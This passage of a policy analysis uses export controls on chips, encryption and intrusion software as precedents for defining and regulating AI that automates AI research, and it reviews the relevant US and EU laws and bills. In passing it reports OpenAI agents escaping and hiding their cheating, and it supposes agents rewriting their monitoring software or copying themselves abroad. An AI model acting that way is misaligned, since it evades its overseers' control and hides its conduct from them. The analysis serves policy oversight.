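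Chinese companies' efforts to get better chips are also evidence that the controls hindered them. When the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules in 2023, it cited reports that these companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China. They would have had less reason to do so if the A800 and H800 had been full substitutes. The evidence that the controls hindered military uses is weaker. One commenter argued that China's weapons rely mainly on older chips made domestically. The bureau conceded that some do, but maintained that advanced chips were still critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design weapons.

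On balance, the controls made training AI models more expensive but did much less to limit running them. That may be acceptable to a government that wants to gain time, but a rule meant to keep a capability out of reach would have failed.

### Licenses for stronger chips

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a license. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials had identified the parameter missing from the earlier rules, and they imposed it by notifying the company directly, without first publishing a new general limit. Within four months the policy changed again, although the chip had not. In July Nvidia said the government had assured it of licenses, and the first ones arrived in August, with officials expecting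 a 15 percent share of the revenue.

A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 went much further. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second still need a license for China, but officials no longer presume they will refuse it. They now judge each application individually if the chip was already on sale in the United States and the exporter meets certain conditions. The rule gives two examples: Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory bandwidth, and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 by its published specifications, so officials had again set a limit to fit a product on the market.

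The drafting responds to earlier problems. Memory bandwidth is now a parameter, and an exporter that leaves a connection between a chip and its memory out of the interconnect figure has to include it in the memory figure, so a designer cannot avoid counting bandwidth by moving it from one category to the other. In 2022 the bureau relied on the manufacturer's brochure, but the 2026 rule requires an independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale to check samples from every shipment before it leaves the country.

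For each product, the rule also limits the combined TPP exported to China to half of the combined TPP shipped to customers in the United States. MTOPS controls never capped total computing power. However, the cap applies to sales of a product, so it does not limit how much computing power one Chinese buyer can accumulate. It also rises as American customers buy more.

### From the chip to the service

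A Chinese company can use a chip that never enters China by renting time on it in a data center in Malaysia and sending its work over the internet. A commenter warned about this after the 2022 rule, and the bureau replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern. The bureau's rule restricting the practice took effect on November 19, 2026.

The Fab's *The October 2023 Reload*, a chapter of an online book about the chip industry, describes Washington as responding to every workaround within six to twelve months. That fits the A800, which lasted eleven months. But the H20 had been on sale for about a year before officials first required a license, and remote access stayed unrestricted for far longer.

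The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to advanced chips anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule calls AI chips "super intelligence" chips because a recent executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence". It also removed the previous administration's export controls on model weights, which had never been enforced.

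The bureau still legally regulates the chip, but whether the chip needs a license now depends on the service it will be used to provide. A data center that bought its chips for permitted customers also needs a license if it later starts supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers. Operators that were already supplying them have 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

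This definition is closer to what the government cares about than any of the earlier ones, because it depends on who uses the computing power, but it is also harder to check. An inspector can measure a chip's TPP in a laboratory, but has to reconstruct what an exporter knew, who owns a customer and what that customer rents. The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see online, is also hard to check. These systems can run on the same chips as a language model, so an inspector can tell whether the exemption applies only by finding out what the chips are being used for.

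"Significant" still comes down to a number. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, the limit is a combined TPP of 12,000,000 at one data center or across "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a single whole. That equals about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

Even at their full theoretical speed on 16-bit numbers, those chips would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, a common legal threshold for a frontier model. The limit is therefore low enough to prevent a frontier training run at a single site. It is less effective at restricting work that can be split into independent pieces, as much automated research can. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers and run separate experiments or research agents with each provider.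 By the law firm's account of the threshold, no single provider would exceed it.

Morrison Foerster published its guide on the day the rule took effect. The guide advised operators with several sites to find out whether the bureau might count those sites together, and to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

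## What happened when export controls defined software by strength or function?

AI research is automated with software, so export controls on software are a closer precedent than controls on machines. In the 1990s the United States limited exports of encryption programs by key length, which ended up permitting only products too weak to protect much. In 2013 the Wassenaar members wrote a control on hacking tools that described what the software does, with no numerical threshold. That control covered people who defend computers as well as people who attack them.

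### Counting bits

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 40-bit keys. Trying every 56-bit key takes 2^16 = 65,536 times as much work as trying every 40-bit key.

The US government controlled encryption because it wanted to keep reading foreign communications. Until late 1996, the State Department treated most encryption as a munition. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2001 report *Encryption Export Controls*, the department generally let companies export products with 40-bit keys. It also allowed some exports of the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES) to banks and to foreign subsidiaries of US companies.

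Key length was a better legal test than MTOPS because it needed no weights or discounts, and two inspectors who examined the same program would get the same answer. Regulators also anticipated that a company could evade the limit by exporting a weak program designed to let the customer plug in stronger encryption later, much like a computer with empty processor slots. The rules called this feature an "open cryptographic interface" and largely excluded products that had one from the easier export procedures.

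Encryption with 40-bit keys gave little protection. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues reported in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (1996) that two French graduate students had recovered a 40-bit key in a few days on their school's idle computers. Anyone with a $400 programmable chip could do it in about five hours, at a cost of eight cents a key. Strong encryption took hardly more computing than weak encryption, so customers had no technical reason to accept the weak kind. An encryption program that met the 40-bit limit couldn't keep its buyer's data secure, whereas a computer just under the MTOPS limit was still a good computer.

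The government wanted exported encryption to be weak. A key length could in principle stop ordinary criminals while still letting an intelligence agency read the message, and 56 bits came close to doing this in 1995. Blaze and colleagues calculated that an attacker with $10,000 of equipment would need a year and a half to find a DES key, while an agency with $300 million would need 12 seconds. But a business that spent $300,000 on custom chips would need only three hours, and cheaper computing would soon help the small attacker too. The researchers recommended at least 75 bits immediately, and 90 for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. They expected computing power per dollar to double every 18 months, which would cancel out about 14 bits over that time.

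In July 1998 EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, announced that it had built a machine to break DES for less than $250,000. The machine tested 88 billion keys a second and found the key to a contest message in 56 hours. That was somewhat lucky, since it had tried only about a quarter of the possible keys:

88 × 10^9 keys a second × 201,600 seconds ≈ 1.8 × 10^16, out of 7.2 × 10^16

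The table shows how long it would take to search every key at the same speed. On average, an attacker finds the key in half that time.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12 seconds | General export limit in 1995 |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9.5 days | DES; widely exportable from December 1998 |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 6.6 years | Cutoff for mass-market products from January 2000 |
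| 90 bits | 1.2 × 10^27 | 450 million years | Minimum that Blaze and colleagues advised |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^20 years | Exportable to most private customers from January 2000 |

The law lagged well behind these figures. At the end of 1996 the Commerce Department took over export controls on commercial encryption and let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery, a system in which a third party holds a spare key that the police can obtain. It dropped that condition on December 31, 1998, five months after EFF broke DES. By then customers could get DES almost anywhere, and EFF cited a count of 281 foreign products that included it.

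The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) ended the limits on encryption strength. From January 14, 2000, once a product had been submitted for technical review, a company could sell it at any key length to private customers everywhere except seven countries that the United States considered sponsors of terrorism. Sales to foreign governments still required a license, except for widely sold retail products. Programmers who published open-source encryption only had to tell the bureau where to find it. A company could also lengthen the keys in a reviewed product without another review if it certified that it had changed nothing else.

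The 56-bit and 64-bit thresholds stayed in the regulations, but they now determined only which procedure applied to a product. Whether a private customer could have strong encryption depended mostly on who the customer was. The remote-access rule for chips moved in the same direction a quarter-century later.

### Code as speech

Encryption controls also raised a constitutional problem, because source code is text that people read. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a paper and a program. He later wrote out the program's steps in English. Bernstein sued after the State Department told him he needed a license to publish any of the three, although it later exempted the paper.

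In May 1999, a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The license rule was therefore a prior restraint, a requirement to get government permission before speaking, which American courts almost never allow. Officials could refuse a license on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy, they had no firm deadline for a final decision, and no judge could review what they decided. The government argued that it was concerned only with what the code did, but the majority held that a text does not lose its protection because it also has a function. It left open whether the same protection extends to object code, the machine-readable version that a computer runs.

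The decision has little force as precedent because the court withdrew it four months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing could take place, and the case ended without a final ruling on the question. Other courts disagreed about how much the function of code should matter. In *Karn*, a federal judge in Washington upheld the State Department's refusal to let an engineer export a diskette of source code, although the department had allowed the export of a book containing the same code. In *Junger v. Daley*, in April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts should consider the code's function when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it.

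A law requiring AI researchers to get a license before publishing training code would face a serious challenge on these grounds. A duty to report how a company uses AI agents internally looks easier to defend because it doesn't stop anyone from publishing, but none of these cases tested one.

Snuffle also exposed a gap in the definition. The rules covered encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short fingerprint and which anyone could download. Bernstein thought the distinction was absurd because a programmer could easily turn a hash function into an encryption program. He wrote Snuffle to prove it, but left out the hash function, so the program could encrypt only after someone added one. Systems that automate research similarly combine a general-purpose model with separate software that gives it tools and tasks. A definition applied to each part alone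 could fail to cover what they do together.

### Describing an intrusion

The 2013 control had a specific target. Companies were selling governments spyware that could take over a suspect's phone or computer, and Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* describes the control as an effort to put such tools under export licensing. A numerical limit would have made no sense, because spyware is not dangerous in proportion to its size or speed. The Wassenaar members described its function instead. Software counted as "intrusion software" if it met two conditions:

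- **Stealth or circumvention:** someone had specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as a sandbox that isolates a program from the rest of the device.
- **Effect:** it extracted data, modified data, or changed the normal path of a program so that the program would execute instructions from outside.

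The definition excluded debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and a few other products. The members also left the intrusion software itself uncontrolled. They required licenses for products specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it, and for the technology (technical know-how) required to develop it. This matched the business they had in mind, in which a vendor sells a police force the console that controls the spyware on a suspect's phone.

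The definition fit ordinary security research equally well. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser and, to prove it is serious, writes a short program that escapes the browser's sandbox and makes the browser run a harmless instruction. Her program meets both conditions. Her explanation of how it works could count as technology for developing intrusion software, and if she emails that explanation to the browser's engineers in another country, she has exported it. The definition applied regardless of whether the device's owner had agreed to the test or the researcher wanted the flaw fixed.

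The US government confirmed this reading when it tried to adopt the control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) stated that the control would cover penetration-testing products, which companies use to probe their own networks, and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Exporters would need a license for every country except Canada. Officials would by default refuse licenses for anything with zero-day capabilities, which exploit flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The bureau promised broad licenses for some customers, but it admitted the rule's impact was "unknown to BIS" and asked the public whether it would harm legitimate research.

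Security researchers said the export rule would hinder responsible reporting of software flaws. Export rules generally exempt published information, but a responsible researcher keeps a flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it, and so could not use that exemption. Researchers who published a flaw immediately, leaving every user exposed, would have had less to fear from the rule. An early critique in Just Security had also warned that governments would struggle to control spyware such as FinFisher without also controlling vulnerability information and automatic software updaters.

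### Adding purpose

The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal, but the United States could not change the international text alone. Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who helped the US delegation renegotiate the control, wrote in The Hill that all the other members had already put it into their own laws. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* recounts that Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker promised in March 2016 to seek the removal of the intrusion-software controls. That December, the other 40 members refused even to narrow them.

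The members agreed to changes a year later. The revised list exempts technology that people share for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them, in order to get it fixed. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. The members added a separate exemption for software limited to installing updates with the owner's permission.

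These exceptions depend on purpose. The researcher's email about the browser flaw contains the same technical details whether she sends it to the browser's maker or to a spyware company, but under the 2017 text, only the email to the spyware company can require a license.

The United States adopted its version in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The US rule includes a license exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which permits sales to most countries but restricts sales to many foreign governments. An exporter can't use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without the owner's authorization. The 2013 definition didn't include authorization, which is the main difference between a penetration test and a criminal intrusion.

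The exception left exporters less certain about how the rule applied, as the remote-access rule for chips did. To apply the exception, an exporter must consider the item, the country, the type of customer and the likely use. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), a law firm's analysis, called the exception "highly fact-specific" and predicted that it would help with only a narrow subset of exports.

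In return, the definition of intrusion software has lasted. Its two conditions are essentially the same today as in 2013, although attackers' tools have changed a great deal, because an intruder still has to get past a device's defenses and do something once inside. By contrast, the 40-bit limit on encryption was already close to useless when Blaze and colleagues tested it against 1995 hardware. Some of the difference comes from procedure, since every Wassenaar member must agree to change the text. But when governments did reopen the text, they changed who and what it exempted and kept its description of an intrusion.

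### "Software that helps develop AI"

A legislature could write a similar functional definition for automated research by regulating "software that helps develop AI". The phrase would not go out of date, but it would cover almost every tool a programmer uses. It would cover compilers, which translate source code into instructions a chip can execute, because they help develop every AI model. It would also cover the coding assistant a student uses for a class project and much of safety research, including software that tests models for dangerous capabilities and Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models.

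Export lawyers would probably use the qualifier "specially designed". It worked tolerably for spyware because a console for controlling infected phones has few other uses. In AI research, it would exempt the wrong things. It would exclude compilers, but it might also exclude a frontier model that is good at AI research, because the developer built it for many kinds of work. It would still cover a small program built only to check new models for hidden flaws.

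The missing element in the definition of intrusion tools was the owner's permission, which is a fact about how people use the tools. A definition of automated AI research therefore probably also needs a condition about use, rather than a better description of the software. That condition might be whether a person reviews what the agents do, or whether the work feeds into the training of a frontier model. With either condition, the definition would not cover the student or the compiler.

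Safety research would still need an exception, which would be harder to write than the one for vulnerability disclosure. A flaw report goes to someone identifiable who can fix the flaw, so an official can partly check whether the exception applies by asking who received the report. Safety research often stays inside the company and uses the same chips and agents as its other work. A better way to supervise a strong model can also help the company train a stronger one. If the exception covered anything a developer called safety research, the developer would decide how far the law applied.

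Lawmakers could tie the exception to a recipient here as well. It might cover tests that a company runs for an outside evaluator or for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, if the evaluator receives the results. Officials could verify that the evaluator received them. But the exception would not have covered Anthropic's supervision experiment unless the company had arranged to share it, so the law would still apply to some useful internal work.

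## How do current laws and bills describe AI that builds AI?

California, New York and the European Union have enacted laws on frontier AI, and members of Congress have proposed several more. None of the enacted laws imposes a duty triggered by AI research automation. They cover it only indirectly, through provisions on companies' internal use of their models or on models that escape control. A voluntary European code mentions it explicitly, as do two proposals in Congress. One of those proposals would only gather information, and the other would only change antitrust law.

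### The enacted laws

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model above a compute threshold and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. Each has to publish a safety framework that explains how it handles "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

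- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law's list of disasters does not include automating AI research. The most relevant provisions cover a company's internal use of its own models. The company's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from that use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of that risk, usually every three months. A developer with thousands of research agents therefore has to consider what they might do, but it can leave out anything that would not lead to one of the listed disasters.

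Suppose a company uses model A to design most of model B, and A introduces a flaw that nobody notices. A year later, B helps a terrorist make a virus. The definition arguably covers this risk, because the company's use of A contributed to an incident involving "a frontier model", and the wording doesn't require A and B to be the same model. But the risk must also be foreseeable, and the company could argue that nobody could have predicted harm from a flaw passed from one model to the next. Now suppose B has no flaw but arrives two years early, before anyone has built defenses against what it can do. An early arrival is not an incident, so the company would have little reason to mention it.

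California also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. That condition would probably have excluded the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher. This clause might have applied to OpenAI's agents, which had tried to hide their cheating, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts. OpenAI would have made the initial judgment about whether the risk was materially higher.

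New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it in early 2026 to follow California's definitions closely, though it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The version they first passed, in June 2025, listed a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a possible safety incident. Even that wording would have missed most automated research, because research agents usually work at an employee's request.

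The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which covers serious effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its articles do not mention automated research, but one of its recitals includes models "training other models" among its examples of risk. Recitals explain the articles but create no duties.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific. Independent experts wrote it in 2025 to explain how companies can comply with the Act, and companies choose whether to sign. Signatories must assess each model the Code covers for the risk of losing control of it. The Code lists models "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" as a possible source of that risk, and it includes the ability to automate AI research and development among the capabilities signatories should consider. But it does not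 define research automation or set a level at which safeguards must begin, and each company sets its own risk levels.

The AI Act also may not cover models that a company never releases. Its duties for general-purpose models generally depend on a company placing a model on the European market. A recital excludes models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that kept its strongest model in-house to design successors could claim this exclusion. The European Commission could reply that designing the next commercial model is essential to a product, and the wording supports either reading.

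| Enacted text | Who is covered | Act or capability named | Who measures it | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above a compute threshold; most duties require revenue over $500 million | Internal use; a model evading control | The company | Published framework, regular summaries and incident reports; fines up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
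| New York RAISE Act | Nearly the same companies | Nearly the same | The company | Similar duties, with incident reports in 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Systemic risk; a recital mentions models training other models | The company, with Commission oversight | Risk assessment, safeguards and incident reports; fines up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
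| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign | Ability to automate AI research; autonomously creating or improving AI | The company, partly with outside evaluators | Risk assessment and safeguards under the company's own framework | In use since 2025; voluntary |

### The proposals in Congress

Members of the U.S. House of Representatives proposed three relevant texts in 2026. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, filed an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* in June. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in July. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (H.R. 10180) in August.

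In September, Senator Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Representative Greg Casar (D-TX) introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The table is based on Stan's (2026) description of the bill's text in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Act or capability named | How anyone would measure it | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
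| Latta amendment | Organizations that coordinate on AI risks | Autonomous improvement of AI that creates "a reasonable risk" of listed harms | A court weighs the companies' evidence | A defense against antitrust claims | Filed June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above a compute threshold; more duties as revenue and AI spending rise | Internal use; a model evading control | Company assessments; licensed outside assessors for the largest companies | Framework, regular summaries and incident reports; fines up to $1 million per violation, counted daily | Introduced July 2026 |
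| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Developers that sign a federal testing agreement | AI used to "facilitate or conduct" AI research | Company metrics and estimates; a federal evaluation | Disclosure on request; no fine | Introduced August 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Any person or company | AI that beats humans in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Oversight by a new federal department | Permanent ban; up to 20 years in prison | Introduced September 2026 |

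The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. A bill that has not become law by then lapses and has to be reintroduced in the next Congress. This applies to the three bills in the table, the AI Kill Switch Act, and Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act. Latta's amendment can take effect only as part of a larger bill, so it will also lapse unless Congress enacts that bill with the amendment in it.

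### Internal use in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of catastrophic risk largely from California. It has the same thresholds for deaths and property damage, the same single-incident requirement, and a nearly identical list of what the model must do. None of the Act's 22 definitions mentions AI doing AI research. The example of models A and B would therefore produce the same arguments under federal law.

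Obernolte changed several provisions in ways that matter for automated research. Developers would have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI's July escape would probably have qualified, though the bill does not define "loss of control". The 72-hour deadline would have begun only when OpenAI learned enough to reasonably believe an incident had occurred. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. That delay would not have counted toward the deadline, although a company whose agents do most of its research needs to notice breaches quickly.

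The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor that the Commerce Department licenses. The assessor would examine risks from internal use as well as from released models and report at least every six months. It could therefore criticize a company for letting agents train models unsupervised, although the bill never names the practice. This is the bill's most promising way to oversee automated research, because the assessor would have access to the company's records and staff and would not have to rely on the company's summaries.

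The assessor would judge whether the company had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning precautions that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. The definition doesn't specify whose benefits count. A company might argue that its research agents will bring forward new medicines worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and that this justifies a substantial chance of disaster. An assessor would struggle to disprove the company's estimate of either the benefit or the risk.

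The bill also differs from California's revenue test. A developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it has spent at least $1 billion on AI and had revenue of more than $50 million. This would cover a well-funded startup whose revenue is below California's $500 million threshold. But a laboratory that spent years automating its research before it sold anything would avoid the main duties under both texts, even if its models were highly advanced.

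The definition of "frontier developer" also contains a drafting error. It relies on technical specifications in "subsection (l)" of the definitions section, but that section has numbered paragraphs and no subsections. The intended reference is almost certainly paragraph 12, since *l* is the twelfth letter and paragraph 12 contains the compute threshold. A court would probably read it that way, but lawmakers should still correct the error because the definition determines who must comply.

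### Monitoring through testing agreements

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act addresses research automation more directly than any other text here. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides says in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the bill responds to the July 2026 letter from AI company employees. Whitesides argued that Washington was "flying blind on how fast this handoff is happening". Harrigan likewise wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to be able to track the capability as it developed.

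The bill would set conditions on the agreements under which the government tests new models before release. CAISI, which is part of NIST, runs these tests, and developers take part voluntarily. NIST's director could sign such an agreement with a frontier developer only if the agreement required the developer to disclose, on request, how far it had used AI to build the model, and if the tests measured the model's own ability to "autonomously facilitate or conduct research on or development of an artificial intelligence system".

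The disclosure covers how people used earlier AI systems to build the new model, while the test covers what the new model could do next. A company might have a model that can run experiments alone but still assign that work to people, or it might rely heavily on agents that need frequent correction. An evaluator who had both the disclosure and the test score would understand the company's position much better than one who had only the score.

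The bill uses "autonomously" only in its provisions on capability and does not define it. If an agent runs a thousand experiments on a question a person chose, an evaluator could call the work autonomous because nobody intervened, or not autonomous because a person set its direction. "Facilitate" broadens the phrase further, because software that automatically corrects typing errors in training code also facilitates AI development. This vagueness is tolerable in a bill that only tells officials what to study, because they can use a strict meaning for one test and a looser one for another, and report both. It would be much riskier in a law that punished a company for having an autonomous system.

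The disclosure provision covers any use of AI to "facilitate or conduct" the research, including uses as minor as code completion, and gives examples of what the director could request. One is a metric that the developer already keeps "in the ordinary course of business", which could be the share of merged code that AI wrote or the number of experiments that agents started. Such figures take little work to disclose, and a company is less likely to have designed them to impress a regulator. But two companies may count different things, making their figures hard to compare, and a company could stop keeping a figure that had become embarrassing.

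The director could also request an estimate of how much AI work the company used "without human review". This category is close to the top level of the scale Epoch AI uses, but the estimate depends on what the company counts. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a week and submits 50 code changes, and an engineer approves all 50 without looking at the steps behind them. The company could report that none of the work went without review if it counts code changes, or that nearly all of it did if it counts actions. Pistillo and colleagues count actions when they estimate how little agent activity people review. The bill partly addresses this problem by letting the director request the method behind the estimate, but it does not settle whether clicking "approve" counts as review.

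The timing leaves a larger gap, because the disclosure concerns the model being tested and the test takes place before deployment. If a company kept its strongest model for internal research and had no plan to release it, that model might never be tested. Whitesides's office warned that the most advanced systems at the leading companies "are not always the ones the public sees". The government could still learn something about such a model if the company used it to build another that it did release, but only after the second model was built.

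The bill does not require developers to sign testing agreements. A company that disliked the new conditions could refuse, and the government would then lose the safety testing as well as the information. But the company would lose the government's help in finding dangerous capabilities and might look as though it had something to hide. It is also unclear whether the restriction on what the director may "enter into" would affect agreements already in force. The bill could plausibly give officials better information, but only from companies that cooperate.

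### An exemption for companies that slow down

Latta's proposal addresses antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Two AI companies that agreed to delay their next models might face a lawsuit. The amendment would protect them if they coordinated exclusively to reduce certain security risks and first notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. It would cover agreements to limit development, training and testing as well as release.

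One of those risks is that AI could autonomously improve AI, or substantially facilitate such improvement, "in a manner that creates a reasonable risk" of a listed consequence. The consequences are:

- substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- disruption of critical infrastructure that is likely to have a significant impact on security, the economy or public health
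- a substantial reduction in people's ability to oversee, control or shut down the AI

This definition separates harmful self-improvement from the ordinary use of coding tools without grading how autonomous the work is. It also doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or a single incident. If agents rewrote their own monitoring software so that engineers could no longer follow their work, the loss of oversight would be enough to meet the definition.

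The amendment's weak point is that it doesn't define "reasonable risk". Another provision in the same list, on stolen or compromised AI, requires a "substantial risk". Courts usually presume that legislators who choose different words mean different things, so "reasonable risk" is probably a lower threshold, but it is unclear how much lower.

An uncertain definition also has different effects here than in a prohibition. Suppose two developers agree that for six months neither will let agents start a large training run without a person's approval. If a customer sues, the developers have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce a covered risk. A broad reading of "reasonable risk" would protect them, but a narrow one could leave them liable. Companies would therefore want the definition read broadly here, but narrowly if the same words triggered a duty. Lawmakers who copied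 Latta's definition into a prohibition would meet much more resistance.

### The ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar would ban a kind of system, whether or not anyone used it for AI research. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their September 3 summary of the then-unreleased bill, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and included systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. According to Stan, the bill they introduced on September 23 instead covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also ban AI capable of disempowering humanity.

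Whether a model meets the definition depends on which humans it has to outperform and how domains are counted. For example, a model tested in ten domains might outperform the average adult in nine, a typical professional in five and the best person in the world in one. The table shows whether that model would be banned under each version of the definition.

| Compared with | Domains won | September 3 summary ("broad range") | September 23 bill ("most") |
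|---|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 9 of 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Typical professional | 5 of 10 | Probably | No |
| World's best | 1 of 10 | No | No |

Someone who wanted a different answer could also change how the list divides domains. A model that excels at programming gains one point if programming counts as one domain, but three if web programming, databases and chip design count separately.

Leading models already outperform most adults at programming, translation, mathematics and answering questions about law or medicine. If the comparison is with an average adult, the September 3 wording plausibly describes products already on sale. The later wording is narrower because it requires a system to exceed human performance, and to do so in most domains. It might still cover current models if they are compared with an average adult on written exams. It would probably exclude them if they had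 to outperform experienced professionals at long, open-ended work.

Even within AI research, a single comparison can support opposite conclusions. In the Anthropic test described earlier, an AI judge preferred Claude Mythos Preview's next step more often than not when a researcher had gone off course, but rarely preferred the models' suggestions when the researcher had chosen well. A prosecutor could cite the first result to show that AI already exceeds human research judgment, and a company could cite the second to deny it.

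These ambiguities matter more in a criminal law because American courts can strike one down as unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits. The bill would also ban developing superintelligence, but a developer often learns what a model can do only by training and testing it. An engineer might complete the banned act before anyone knew the model counted as superintelligence. The bill's temporary pause on advanced AI avoids this problem by using a compute threshold, since a company can calculate in advance how much compute it will use.

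The sponsors often describe their target as AI that people can't control. Grabien's interview transcript *Dem Rep. Casar* quotes Casar describing superintelligence as AI so powerful that it "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". The performance test would ban a system that beats people at nearly every task, even if it shuts down when told to, but would permit a much weaker agent that can copy itself to servers abroad, where nobody can reach it. Officials might be able to ban that agent under the clause on disempowering humanity, but they would have to show that it could disempower humanity, and no safe test could demonstrate that directly.

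Sanders justifies the ban by saying that the companies admit they are losing control and should not be allowed to build anything more advanced. Several of their employees agree. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", and reports that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

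Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach" than a ban, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar acknowledged that others, including people in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry sets safety limits according to its own tolerance for risk. A more precise definition could answer part of Steinhauser's objection by letting lawmakers ban less, although neither objection is about the definition itself.

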